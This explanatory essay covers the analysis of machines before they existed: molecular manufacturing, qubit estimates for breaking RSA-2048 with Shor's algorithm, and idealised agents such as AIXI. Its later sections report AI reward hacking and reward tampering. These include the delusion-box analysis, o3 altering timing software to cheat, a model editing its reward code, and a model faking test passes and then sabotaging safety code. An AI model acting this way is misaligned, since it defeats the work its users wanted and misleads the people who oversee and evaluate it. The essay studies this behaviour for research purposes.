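Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, those percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years, so he rounded towards caution. The percentages are hard to check, because nobody has a scale for measuring such progress. If ability instead grew by a fixed proportion each year, a field that was 10 per cent of the way there would need only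 three or four more doublings. His estimate also assumes that people continue to do the work at about the present rate. But his main point does not depend on these numbers. It is that Drexler never argued for an early date nearly as carefully as he argued for feasibility.

Open Philanthropy interviewed five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and Jones, and concluded that there was no scientific consensus even on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible in principle. Most of the interviewees found some form of it plausible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. About a decade has now passed without either the investment or the agreement, so the forecast remains untested. The interviewees agreed that, unless there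 was a large secret project, anyone following the field closely would be very unlikely to be taken by surprise.

### What works in 2026

Experimenters have made steady but slow progress in arranging atoms in flat patterns on surfaces. In 1990 Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms at four degrees above absolute zero. In 2016 a group at Delft stored a kilobyte of data by arranging gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. Researchers also use microscope tips to mark the places in silicon where single phosphorus atoms will settle, to make parts for quantum computers.

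The main results for solid diamondoid parts are still calculations. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical set of tools and reactions for building diamond, and Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had followed it up directly. The British physicist Philip Moriarty obtained public grants to test mechanosynthesis with microscopes. But when Rintamaki, then at Stanford, planned his own experiments in 2024, his first goal was to repeat the Japanese group's 2003 work with silicon atoms.

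Biologists and chemists have moved much faster with soft materials. Drexler had recommended this route in 1981, proposing that people learn to design proteins and use them to build machinery that could position reactive molecules. At the time nobody could design a protein reliably. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for doing so by computer. In 2022 his group made protein rings that turn on protein axles, though only heat moves them and they turn both ways at random. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps. DNA has proved even easier to shape. Since 2006 researchers have folded long strands into chosen forms, a technique called DNA origami, and in 2022 a group in Munich built a DNA motor that turns in one direction in an alternating electric field.

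These results are equally encouraging for the path that Drexler described in 1981 and for Jones, who wanted engineers to learn from cells. They do not yet bear on the dry, stiff machines of *Nanosystems*. Drexler and Jones both told Open Philanthropy that soft materials were more promising, but Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones.

| Part of the design | Evidence by 2026 |
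|---|---|
| Placing single atoms by mechanical force | Shown in the laboratory, for a few kinds of atom on cold surfaces |
| Sliding parts with very low friction | Shown with carbon nanotubes |
| A solid diamondoid part built by placing molecules | Calculated only |
| A million placements a second by one device | Calculated only |
| A rod-logic computer | Calculated and partly simulated |
| A robotic arm of four million atoms | Outlined, without a complete atomic design |
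| The ten-stage factory | Outlined, with estimates of mass, speed and energy |

The third row matters most, because every row below it depends on it. A laboratory could test it by building a block of diamondoid a few atoms high and checking that each atom was in the right place. The test would need a microscope tip that could be reloaded many times and a handful of reactions that worked nearly every time, but no factory or arm. If the reactions failed on corners and edges for reasons common to all the tools chemists tried, Smalley's later objection would look much stronger. If they worked, researchers could turn to speed and dirt, where Jones expected the trouble.

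## Quantum computers: algorithms written before the machine

Much like molecular manufacturing, quantum computing began with careful analysis of a machine that nobody could build. But it later attracted laboratories, rival companies and large budgets, so researchers have redone the analysis many times and can compare it with real hardware. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, worked out how a quantum computer could factor large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply to make them. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, he wrote of a "hypothetical quantum computer". Experimenters demonstrated the first quantum logic gate in 1995.

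### What Shor's algorithm does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A full description of 300 qubits takes 2³⁰⁰ weights, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. But measuring the qubits gives only one string of 0s and 1s and destroys the superposition. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel before the measurement.

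Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor numbers by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one divides successive powers of 2 by 15 and records the remainders: 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on. The pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours only share a factor with the target, which an ordinary computer can quickly extract. The method sometimes fails and must be repeated with another number in place of 2. For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is far too long to step through. A quantum computer would calculate the remainders for a superposition of all the powers and cancel whatever does not fit the repeat.

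This mattered because RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its common version, RSA-2048, uses 2,048-bit numbers (617 decimal digits). *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best attack with ordinary computers at about 2¹¹² operations, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second more than 160 million years. With Shor's algorithm, the work grows roughly as the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by only about eight.

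In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor recalls that he made little progress until he read a paper by Dan Simon, which showed that an imaginary quantum computer could solve a contrived problem much faster than any real computer could. Simon's problem had no practical use, but Shor went on to find an algorithm for one that did. *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution* credits Shor's result with greatly increasing interest among scientists and funding agencies.

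### Noise and error correction

Shor designed his algorithm for perfect qubits, but heat, vibration and stray fields disturb real ones. If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a calculation of 1,000 operations has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error. For 10,000 operations, the chance is less than a hundredth of a per cent. Factoring an RSA number takes billions of operations. Several prominent physicists thought in the mid-1990s that this noise would rule out large quantum computers.

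Engineers protect ordinary data by repetition. If a computer stores three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only about three times in a million. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, but in 1995 Shor published a way to spread the state of one qubit over nine and find errors by comparing them, without reading the state. Theorists then proved that if the error rate of the hardware, or physical, qubits is below a certain threshold, adding more of them can make the protected, or logical, qubit as reliable as anyone wants. After that, the case for Shor's algorithm depended on an error rate that experimenters could measure and try to reduce.

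### From an algorithm to a number of qubits

Researchers make a resource estimate to find out how large the computer has to be. They choose a version of the algorithm and make assumptions about how often the hardware fails, how fast it runs and which qubits can interact. Then they pick an error-correcting code strong enough for a calculation of that length, and estimate how many physical qubits and hours the calculation would take.

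Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, assumed a flat square grid on which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours. One operation in 1,000 fails, a round of error checks takes a microsecond, and the control electronics need ten microseconds to react to a measurement. To factor a number of n bits, their method uses

3n + 0.002n log₂ n

logical qubits, or about 6,190 for RSA-2048. It also takes 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. These gates dominate the cost because each uses up specially prepared "magic states", which parts of the chip called factories have to produce. The total came to 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours, or about 3,200 physical qubits for each logical one. Gidney and Ekerå called such figures ballpark estimates.

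Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) kept all these hardware assumptions and brought the count below a million. It used the surface code, which stores a logical qubit in a square patch of 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, where a larger d gives better protection. A run involves about 6.9 × 10¹³ rounds in which some logical qubit could fail. If the chance of failure in each is 10⁻¹⁵, about 93 per cent of runs avoid error. Gidney found that d = 25 achieves this, which takes 2 × 26² = 1,352 physical qubits per patch. Idle qubits can be kept in denser "cold storage".

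| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Storage for active qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

One run takes about 12 hours, and factoring takes 9.2 runs on average. Allowing for runs lost to errors, the total is 4.96 days.

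Gidney rounded these results up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, report that his circuit, when simulated, needs 1,435 logical qubits at its widest point, 24 more than the first two rows of the table allow. Keeping the extra 24 in active storage would add about 32,000 physical qubits, which fit easily within the slack.

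Most of the reduction in qubits came from changes to the arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that calculating with an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher used fewer by working with remainders on division by thousands of small primes and keeping only an approximate result. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion. The rest of the reduction came from the denser storage and a way to make magic states with fewer resources.

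The new design is also about 16 times slower than the old one, so the number of qubits multiplied by days of running time fell only modestly, from 5.9 million in 2019 to 4.5 million in 2025. The gain is larger for builders who struggle to make qubits and can wait a week. The older method could not make good use of extra time, and even when given six days it needed 16 million qubits, about 18 times as many as the new design.

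### The estimates of 2026

Gidney saw no way to cut the count by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, and the lower estimates that followed did change them. The first five rows below come from Gidney and Ekerå's comparison of earlier work.

| Date | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time | Notable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6.5 billion | 410 days | 0.2% errors, slow error checks |
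| 2010 | 620 million | 10 days | 0.1% errors, fast checks |
| 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 0.1% errors |
| 2017 | 230 million | 3.7 days | Any two qubits can interact |
| 2019 | 170 million | 1 day | Very fast checks |
| 2019, Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 2025, Gidney | 0.9 million | 5 days | The same |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Ten connections per qubit |
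| September 2026 | 120,820 | Up to a month | Eight fixed connections per qubit |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | One of the two kinds of error almost never occurs |

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), the February design, uses codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware but need links between distant qubits. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google-led team (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues) objected that nobody had simulated these codes extensively or had an efficient program for working out which qubits had gone wrong. They thought a larger machine with simple wiring might be easier to build. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) partly meets the objection to the wiring but needs about 20,000 more qubits.

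The October estimate comes from the French company Alice & Bob, which builds "cat qubits". These can suppress bit flips, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse, so the code has to correct only the other kind of error. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, assume that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. That is more than a million times longer than the 44 minutes the company has measured, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. For a much more believable bit-flip time of about an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate 45,000 qubits, which is still few.

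The company Oratomic gave an even lower estimate of the qubits needed in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). It expects that a machine with 26,000 qubits, each a single atom, would break a common elliptic-curve key, which is shorter than an RSA key, in a few days. RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times as long. Both companies have an interest in showing that their own kind of qubit needs the smallest machine, and nobody can yet check either estimate by running the calculation.

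Li and colleagues used a language model to search for better circuits rather than change the hardware. They reduced the Toffoli count to just below one billion, but with 2,433 logical qubits. They gave no physical qubit count to compare with the others.

### What people did with noisy machines

Experimenters, meanwhile, had a few dozen noisy qubits and wanted results from them. The physicist John Preskill called such machines noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) devices in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018). In *Simulating quantum field theory with a quantum computer* (2018), he wrote that they would have between 50 and a few hundred qubits, too many for a supercomputer to simulate by brute force, but that noise would probably overwhelm the signal after about 1,000 gates. He hoped for practical uses but was not sure there would be any.

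Variational algorithms, which date from 2014, suit these limits well. The quantum computer runs a circuit with adjustable settings, for example to represent the electrons in a molecule. The circuit is short, which leaves less time for errors. An ordinary computer reads the result, changes the settings and tries again until it finds the lowest energy. But each measurement is partly random, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. With many qubits, changing any one setting may also alter the result too little to notice. In 2020 Google used 12 qubits to model a chain of hydrogen atoms, a calculation that is easy for an ordinary computer. The approach has produced many papers but no generally accepted case of solving a useful problem that ordinary computers could not.

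Other teams looked for any task on which a quantum computer would outperform a classical one. In 2019 Google ran random circuits on Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits, and sampled the output in about 200 seconds. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. By 2022 a Chinese group had done a comparable job in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. Preskill had already warned, in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), that NISQ machines would not change the world by themselves and were best seen as a step towards better ones.

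Sampling results are also hard to verify, because checking them gets harder as the task gets harder for ordinary computers. In July, IBM (2026) announced a partial solution, a sampling task whose structure reveals errors during the run. The calculation used 70 logical qubits and took about 15 minutes, though the samples have no practical use in themselves. IBM says the leading classical methods it tried would take infeasibly long, but classical programmers have overturned such claims before.

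### Where the hardware stands

The noisy machines have been most useful for testing error correction. In October 2026 Quantinuum reported that its 98-qubit machine Helios, which uses charged atoms, had stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of checks. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives the comparable figure for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip as 772. Gidney's design needs far more than this, as the next table shows. The figures on the right come from different machines, and *Quantum Horizon* (2026) supplies the first two.

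| | Gidney's 2025 design | Best reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits in one machine | 897,864 | About 1,200 |
| Logical qubits | About 1,400 | 96 |
| Error per logical qubit per round | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Costly logical gates in one run | About 700 million | 468 |

The error rate may be the easiest of these to improve. On Helios it fell about twelvefold when the logical qubit grew from 7 physical qubits to 19, and again from 19 to 37. Six more steps at that rate would bring it to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹², with 271 physical qubits in each logical one. *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a consistent projection from Quantinuum of 100 very reliable logical qubits from about 30,000 physical ones. But the six-step estimate extends a pattern seen over only two steps. The record is also for storage only, and simple operations between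 two logical qubits failed about ten times as often.

Speed is another problem for trapped-atom machines. Babbush and colleagues estimate that their basic operations are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than those of superconducting chips. At that rate, a calculation that takes five days on a superconducting chip would take 1.4 to 14 years.

### Replacing encryption without a date

Shor's algorithm has already changed how people protect data, though it has never broken a key that anyone relied on. In 2016 the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit encryption methods that a quantum computer could not break. Quantum computers then had fewer than twenty qubits, and estimates of the number needed to break RSA-2048 ran to hundreds of millions. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November it issued a draft proposal to deprecate RSA-2048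 and similar systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031 and the rest by 2035, and European Union governments chose the end of 2030 as the deadline for high-risk uses.

These bodies did not need to agree on when the machine would arrive. The cryptographer Michele Mosca had explained why with a simple sum. Say a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years and the hospital needs 8 years to replace its encryption. An attacker can copy the encrypted records now and decrypt them later, so the hospital is safe only if no suitable quantum computer appears for 23 years. Nobody has good grounds to be confident of that, so the hospital has to start replacing its encryption now. Gidney supports the draft NIST dates for this reason. He does not expect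 a large enough machine by 2030, but he prefers security that does not depend on quantum computing progressing slowly.

To justify the expense, officials had to think the machine feasible and also reasonably likely within a few decades. They also had a remedy, since the new methods run on ordinary computers. An attack might be cheap once the machine exists. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) uses a price of $1,000 an hour for its rough estimates, and at that price Gidney's five-day calculation would cost about $119,000.

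Babbush and colleagues worry that people who overestimate how large a quantum computer must be to break today's cryptography will delay replacing it. They calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could take only minutes to break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin. To avoid helping attackers, they kept the circuits secret and published a mathematical proof that they had them. By June 2026 an independent group had openly published a design with similar resource requirements for the main step, so secrecy kept such a design from attackers for a few months at most.

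### An upper bound that kept falling

A resource estimate puts an upper bound on what a task needs, much as Drexler's designs put a lower bound on capability. If the design is sound, that many qubits are enough, though another design may need fewer. Between 2009 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of about 7,000. The 2012 estimate was higher than the 2010 one because its design used more qubits to run nine times faster.

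The bound holds only if the hardware assumptions are correct. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney assumed a perfect grid, whereas real chips have defective qubits that designers must work around. A real machine might therefore need more than a million qubits even if nobody finds a flaw in the algorithm. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a smaller test, a 512-bit code-breaking problem that ordinary computers can already solve. It would take about 6,700 of their cat qubits and 21 minutes. Because it uses all the same building blocks as breaking RSA-2048, success would be good evidence for the larger estimates.

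The early estimates were a poor guide to dates. If, purely for illustration, the number of qubits doubles every two years from the 1,121 in IBM's 2023 Condor chip, the 2012 estimate of a billion qubits implies a machine in about 2063. At the same rate of hardware growth, the 2019 estimate implies 2052 and the 2025 estimate 2043. A forecaster cannot simply assume that the estimates will keep falling, because Gidney may be right that better design can achieve little more on the same hardware.

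## Idealised AI agents: reasoning about systems with near-unlimited computation

Shor could analyse a quantum computer before anyone had built one because physicists had equations for how it would behave. Nobody has such equations for a very capable AI system, so some researchers have instead analysed an ideal agent, a mathematical description of something that always makes the best decision, to see what real systems might do as they improve. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) called this work exploratory engineering and admitted that they were stretching the term slightly beyond Drexler's definition. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.

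Muehlhauser and Hibbard hoped to learn about whole classes of future AI systems from the systems' mathematical structure. Engineers can't do this by testing AI systems or proving things about their code, because both methods require a particular system to examine. Their precedent was a 1973 paper in which Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. Computer security researchers then worked on the problem for years.

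### How AIXI chooses an action

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised the ideal agent AIXI around 2000. A chess computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. AIXI does the same for any situation, but it does not know the rules, so it has to consider every set of rules that might apply.

AIXI treats each possible world as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. This weighting favours simple explanations. After every step, AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it saw. It then works out how much reward each possible action would lead to in each remaining world, averages the results using the weights,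 and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and the agent has one action left. Under the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the 13-bit program, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 5. The programs have weights of 8/9 and 1/9, so the expected reward is 0.89 for pressing left and 0.56 for pressing right. AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 10 instead of 5, AIXI would press right, because the larger reward would outweigh the 13-bit program's lower weight.

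Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole procedure in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the present step and m is the last one. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. A program is written q, its length in bits is ℓ(q), and U is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given history. The square brackets hold the total reward from now on, and "arg max" picks the action that maximises the expression after it. Maximising and summing alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

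AIXI is the best possible agent only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that another agent may earn more reward in some individual world, but none has a higher expected reward across all computable worlds with these weights. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that an unlucky choice of language can keep AIXI on one course of action for as long as that course goes tolerably well.

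### Finite versions

No computer can run AIXI. To apply the formula, it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs match the history, but some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. Hutter calls AIXI "only limit-computable", which means that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right action but could not determine when it had. Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering for this reason. They rely instead on variants that a finite computer could run, which assume that the world contains a finite amount of information.

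Hutter's own variant, AIXItl, is computable, but nobody could build a computer to run it on programs of any interesting length. It considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps, and the work for each action grows roughly as t × 2ˡ. If l is 200 bits, about the length of 25 typed characters, there are 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ programs to consider. A machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10³⁵ steps.

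A much smaller variant, MC-AIXI-CTW, does run. It uses a restricted class of world models and samples possible futures at random. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter called its performance impressive in 2012. Muehlhauser and Hibbard were more cautious about the approach, noting that some experts doubted it would lead to human-level AI.

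Drexler had to describe a machine that could exist, because he was claiming that such machines were possible. Muehlhauser and Hibbard did not have to, because their claim is conditional. They argue that any agent that learns a model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected reward would behave in a certain way. The conclusion also applies to a less powerful agent if it has the same structure and calculates well enough. But if future AI systems have a different structure, a design margin of extra computing power will not make the argument apply to them.

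### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an AIXI-like agent would do if it could tamper with its own senses. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its observations before they arrive. Researchers call the resulting behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains and neglected to eat.

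Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent:

| What the agent maximises | Does it keep using the delusion box? |
|---|---|
| Reward that arrives with its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to produce those observations sooner |
| Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
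| Knowledge of its environment | No, because the box hides what it could learn |

For the reward-maximiser, they worked out when tampering becomes the better choice. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to there being a delusion box, and let r be its average reward per step if it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The first is larger when

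P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.8 by honest work will therefore use the box once it is more than 83 per cent sure the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become that sure. They present most of their results as arguments rather than full proofs.

### A robot that sorts parcels

Suppose a robot sorts 100 parcels and receives a reward of 1 whenever a camera detects a parcel landing in the right bin. The robot is right 80 per cent of the time, so it can expect a total reward of 80. It could instead start by altering the camera so that it always registers success, which would take as long as sorting five parcels. If that works, the robot receives 1 for each of the remaining 95 steps without sorting anything. If it fails, somebody switches the robot off and it receives nothing.

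With a 90 per cent chance of success, tampering is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, more than honest work. Tampering has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is above about 84 per cent. The robot can choose it without malice or faulty reasoning, because its designers wanted sorted parcels but gave it a reason to tamper with the camera.

If there are only 20 parcels, sorting is worth 16 and successful tampering at most 15, so the robot sorts. Even if tampering were certain to succeed, it would be worth more than sorting only for jobs of more than 25 parcels. A reward-maximiser is therefore more likely to tamper on a long job, and designers can reduce its incentive to do so by keeping jobs short or making the camera harder to reach.

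Hutter had guessed that AIXI would probably not take "drugs" in this sense because a drugged agent might soon die and lose its future reward. That risk makes tampering less attractive if tampering leaves the robot unable to look after itself, but a robot could set the camera to report success and still watch for anyone coming to switch it off. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, they argued that the best reward-maximiser with a delusion box acts just like an agent that aims only to survive.

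### Changing what the agent cares about

Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion about reward without using a delusion box. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents of this kind will alter whatever part of their surroundings produces the reward. If people hand out the rewards, for example, the agent will try to replace them with a machine that does so more reliably. He proposed building value learners instead. A value learner starts with many possible utility functions, rules that score how good an outcome is, and gives each a probability. It updates the probabilities as evidence comes in and chooses the action with the highest expected score:

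a = arg max Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a possible history of the world and U is a possible utility function. A parcel robot of this type would treat the camera's report as evidence of what its owners want, and a report from a camera it had altered would be poor evidence.

The designers have to tell the agent what counts as evidence, and the agent might exploit a mistake. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses agents that shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. For example, persuading its owners to want fewer parcels sorted might be easier for a value learner than sorting them.

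Hibbard's solution, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), was for an agent to first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of the model. The idea came from thinking about his dogs, which were out of sight but which he believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs themselves, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they were. A parcel robot designed this way would count parcels in the right bins. Altering the camera would leave the bins unchanged and make it harder to see where the parcels were.

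He tested the idea on two very small artificial worlds. In one, the agent can see a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch. By watching, it can get three steps out of four right and guess the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It leaves its observations alone because if it overrode them, it could only guess, and would average 0.5.

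Muehlhauser and Hibbard reduce the solution to three conditions. The agent must have some advance knowledge of a partly random environment, it must have a utility function instead of a reward signal, and its designers must define that function in terms of the agent's model of the world. Randomness gives the agent a lasting reason to observe its environment. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

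These results are narrower than they may sound. Hibbard says he showed the effect by example and did not prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they want in terms that will match something in a model the agent has not yet learned. "Parcels in the right bins" may be manageable, but "customers are satisfied" would be much harder. If they mistakenly define utility as the camera's output, the robot will tamper with the camera as before. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example to show that basing utility on the state of the world does not always prevent tampering.

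Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that a learned model is always an approximation, so the utility calculated from it is too. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with so poor a model would have worse problems than wireheading. But subtle errors are more troubling. For example, a robot could model parcels very well and still be slightly wrong about which ones its owners consider correctly sorted.

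### Reward in training and reward in AIXI

Today's AI systems do not work the way AIXI does. AIXI calculates future reward every time it chooses. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives scores, need not calculate reward at all. In a simple form of such training, the training program changes the network's parameters θ after each attempt by

Δθ = ηR∇ log π(a)

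where R is the reward, η is a small step size, π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Actions that happened to earn a high reward become more common. In the AIXI formula, the reward sits inside the decision itself. Here it is in the training program, and when training ends it disappears from the process altogether.

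A network that sorted parcels throughout its training and never touched the camera has had no training that favoured touching it, and may just have acquired good sorting habits. In his 2019 work on AI, Drexler likewise argues that reinforcement-learning systems are not equivalent to agents that seek reward. The training formula doesn't require a network to reason about its score, but training could still produce one that does, because such a network might score better on many different tasks.

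An ideal agent also leaves out things that affect how real systems behave. AIXI has unlimited computation and stands outside the world it acts on, while a real agent runs on a computer that other people or programs can alter. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention a surprising result from Orseau and Ring that if the environment can change an agent's memory, then in some situations a very simple agent that acts partly at random does better than the most intelligent possible deterministic one. Unlike AIXI, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them a reward, so they start with human habits and ideas about what people mean by a request.

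### Reward hacking in 2025

Despite these differences, some trained models exploit the way people score them, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In some, it altered or misled the software that timed its programs instead of making them faster. On a larger set of tasks, it tried to cheat in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. METR thought this was probably because the model could see all of the scoring code in the first set but generally not in the second. When METR asked o3 whether the user had wanted this behaviour, it answered no every time.

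Ring and Orseau's inequality roughly predicts the difference between the two sets of tasks, since an agent tampers when it is confident that tampering will work. A simpler explanation is that a model that earned high scores in training by exploiting faulty tests will look for such faults again, and can find them more easily when it can read the scoring code. Ring and Orseau mention a much simpler case, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which soon learns to drive in circles, and its behaviour can be explained without supposing that it knows what a reward is.

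To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can give a model a chance to change its reward directly, in a way it has not met in training. A true reward-maximiser should take it whenever the expected gain is large enough. Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2024. Its researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent. This shows that a model that has learned to game tasks can go on to tamper with its own reward, as people worried about wireheading had feared. But this model did so rarely, whereas AIXI would have tampered almost every time it saw an advantage.

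In another Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, a model trained on programming tasks learned to make tests appear to pass. It then also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it kept exploiting them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had been told the behaviour meant. AIXI's formula has no separate term for this.

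The reports are therefore good evidence for the general warning that capable systems will find gaps between what designers measure and what they want, but much weaker evidence for the more specific picture of an agent that seizes its reward signal and then protects it. More than ten years before METR saw a language model exploit a scoring system it could reach, Ring and Orseau described agents that would do this, although they could not have said how often a particular model would.

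### Drexler's alternative: many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) started from how people develop AI systems and what they use them for. He objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one rational agent. Economists developed the rational agent as a simplified model of a human decision-maker, and he thought it a poor guide to software.

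Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another, and then its task is over. More knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry would make it a better translator, perhaps far better than any person, but it would not need plans about the future of the world. Drexler proposed that people could get general intelligence by combining many such services, including one that develops new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

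Drexler also argued that if AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over those of AI researchers. AI would then speed up AI development without any single system rewriting itself. Development would stay separate from use. A company that makes self-driving cars, for instance, can gather experience from a whole fleet, train a better driving system in one place, and test it before sending it out. For Drexler, agents are one kind of product among others, and a self-transforming general agent would add risk without offering much that services could not.

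This reasoning differs from that in *Nanosystems*. Drexler can show that services might do the work of a general agent, which is a claim about feasibility. But his conclusion that developers will have little reason to build such agents depends on what customers will pay for and how companies will compete. He had earlier kept such human choices out of exploratory engineering. He acknowledges that services could help malicious people and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

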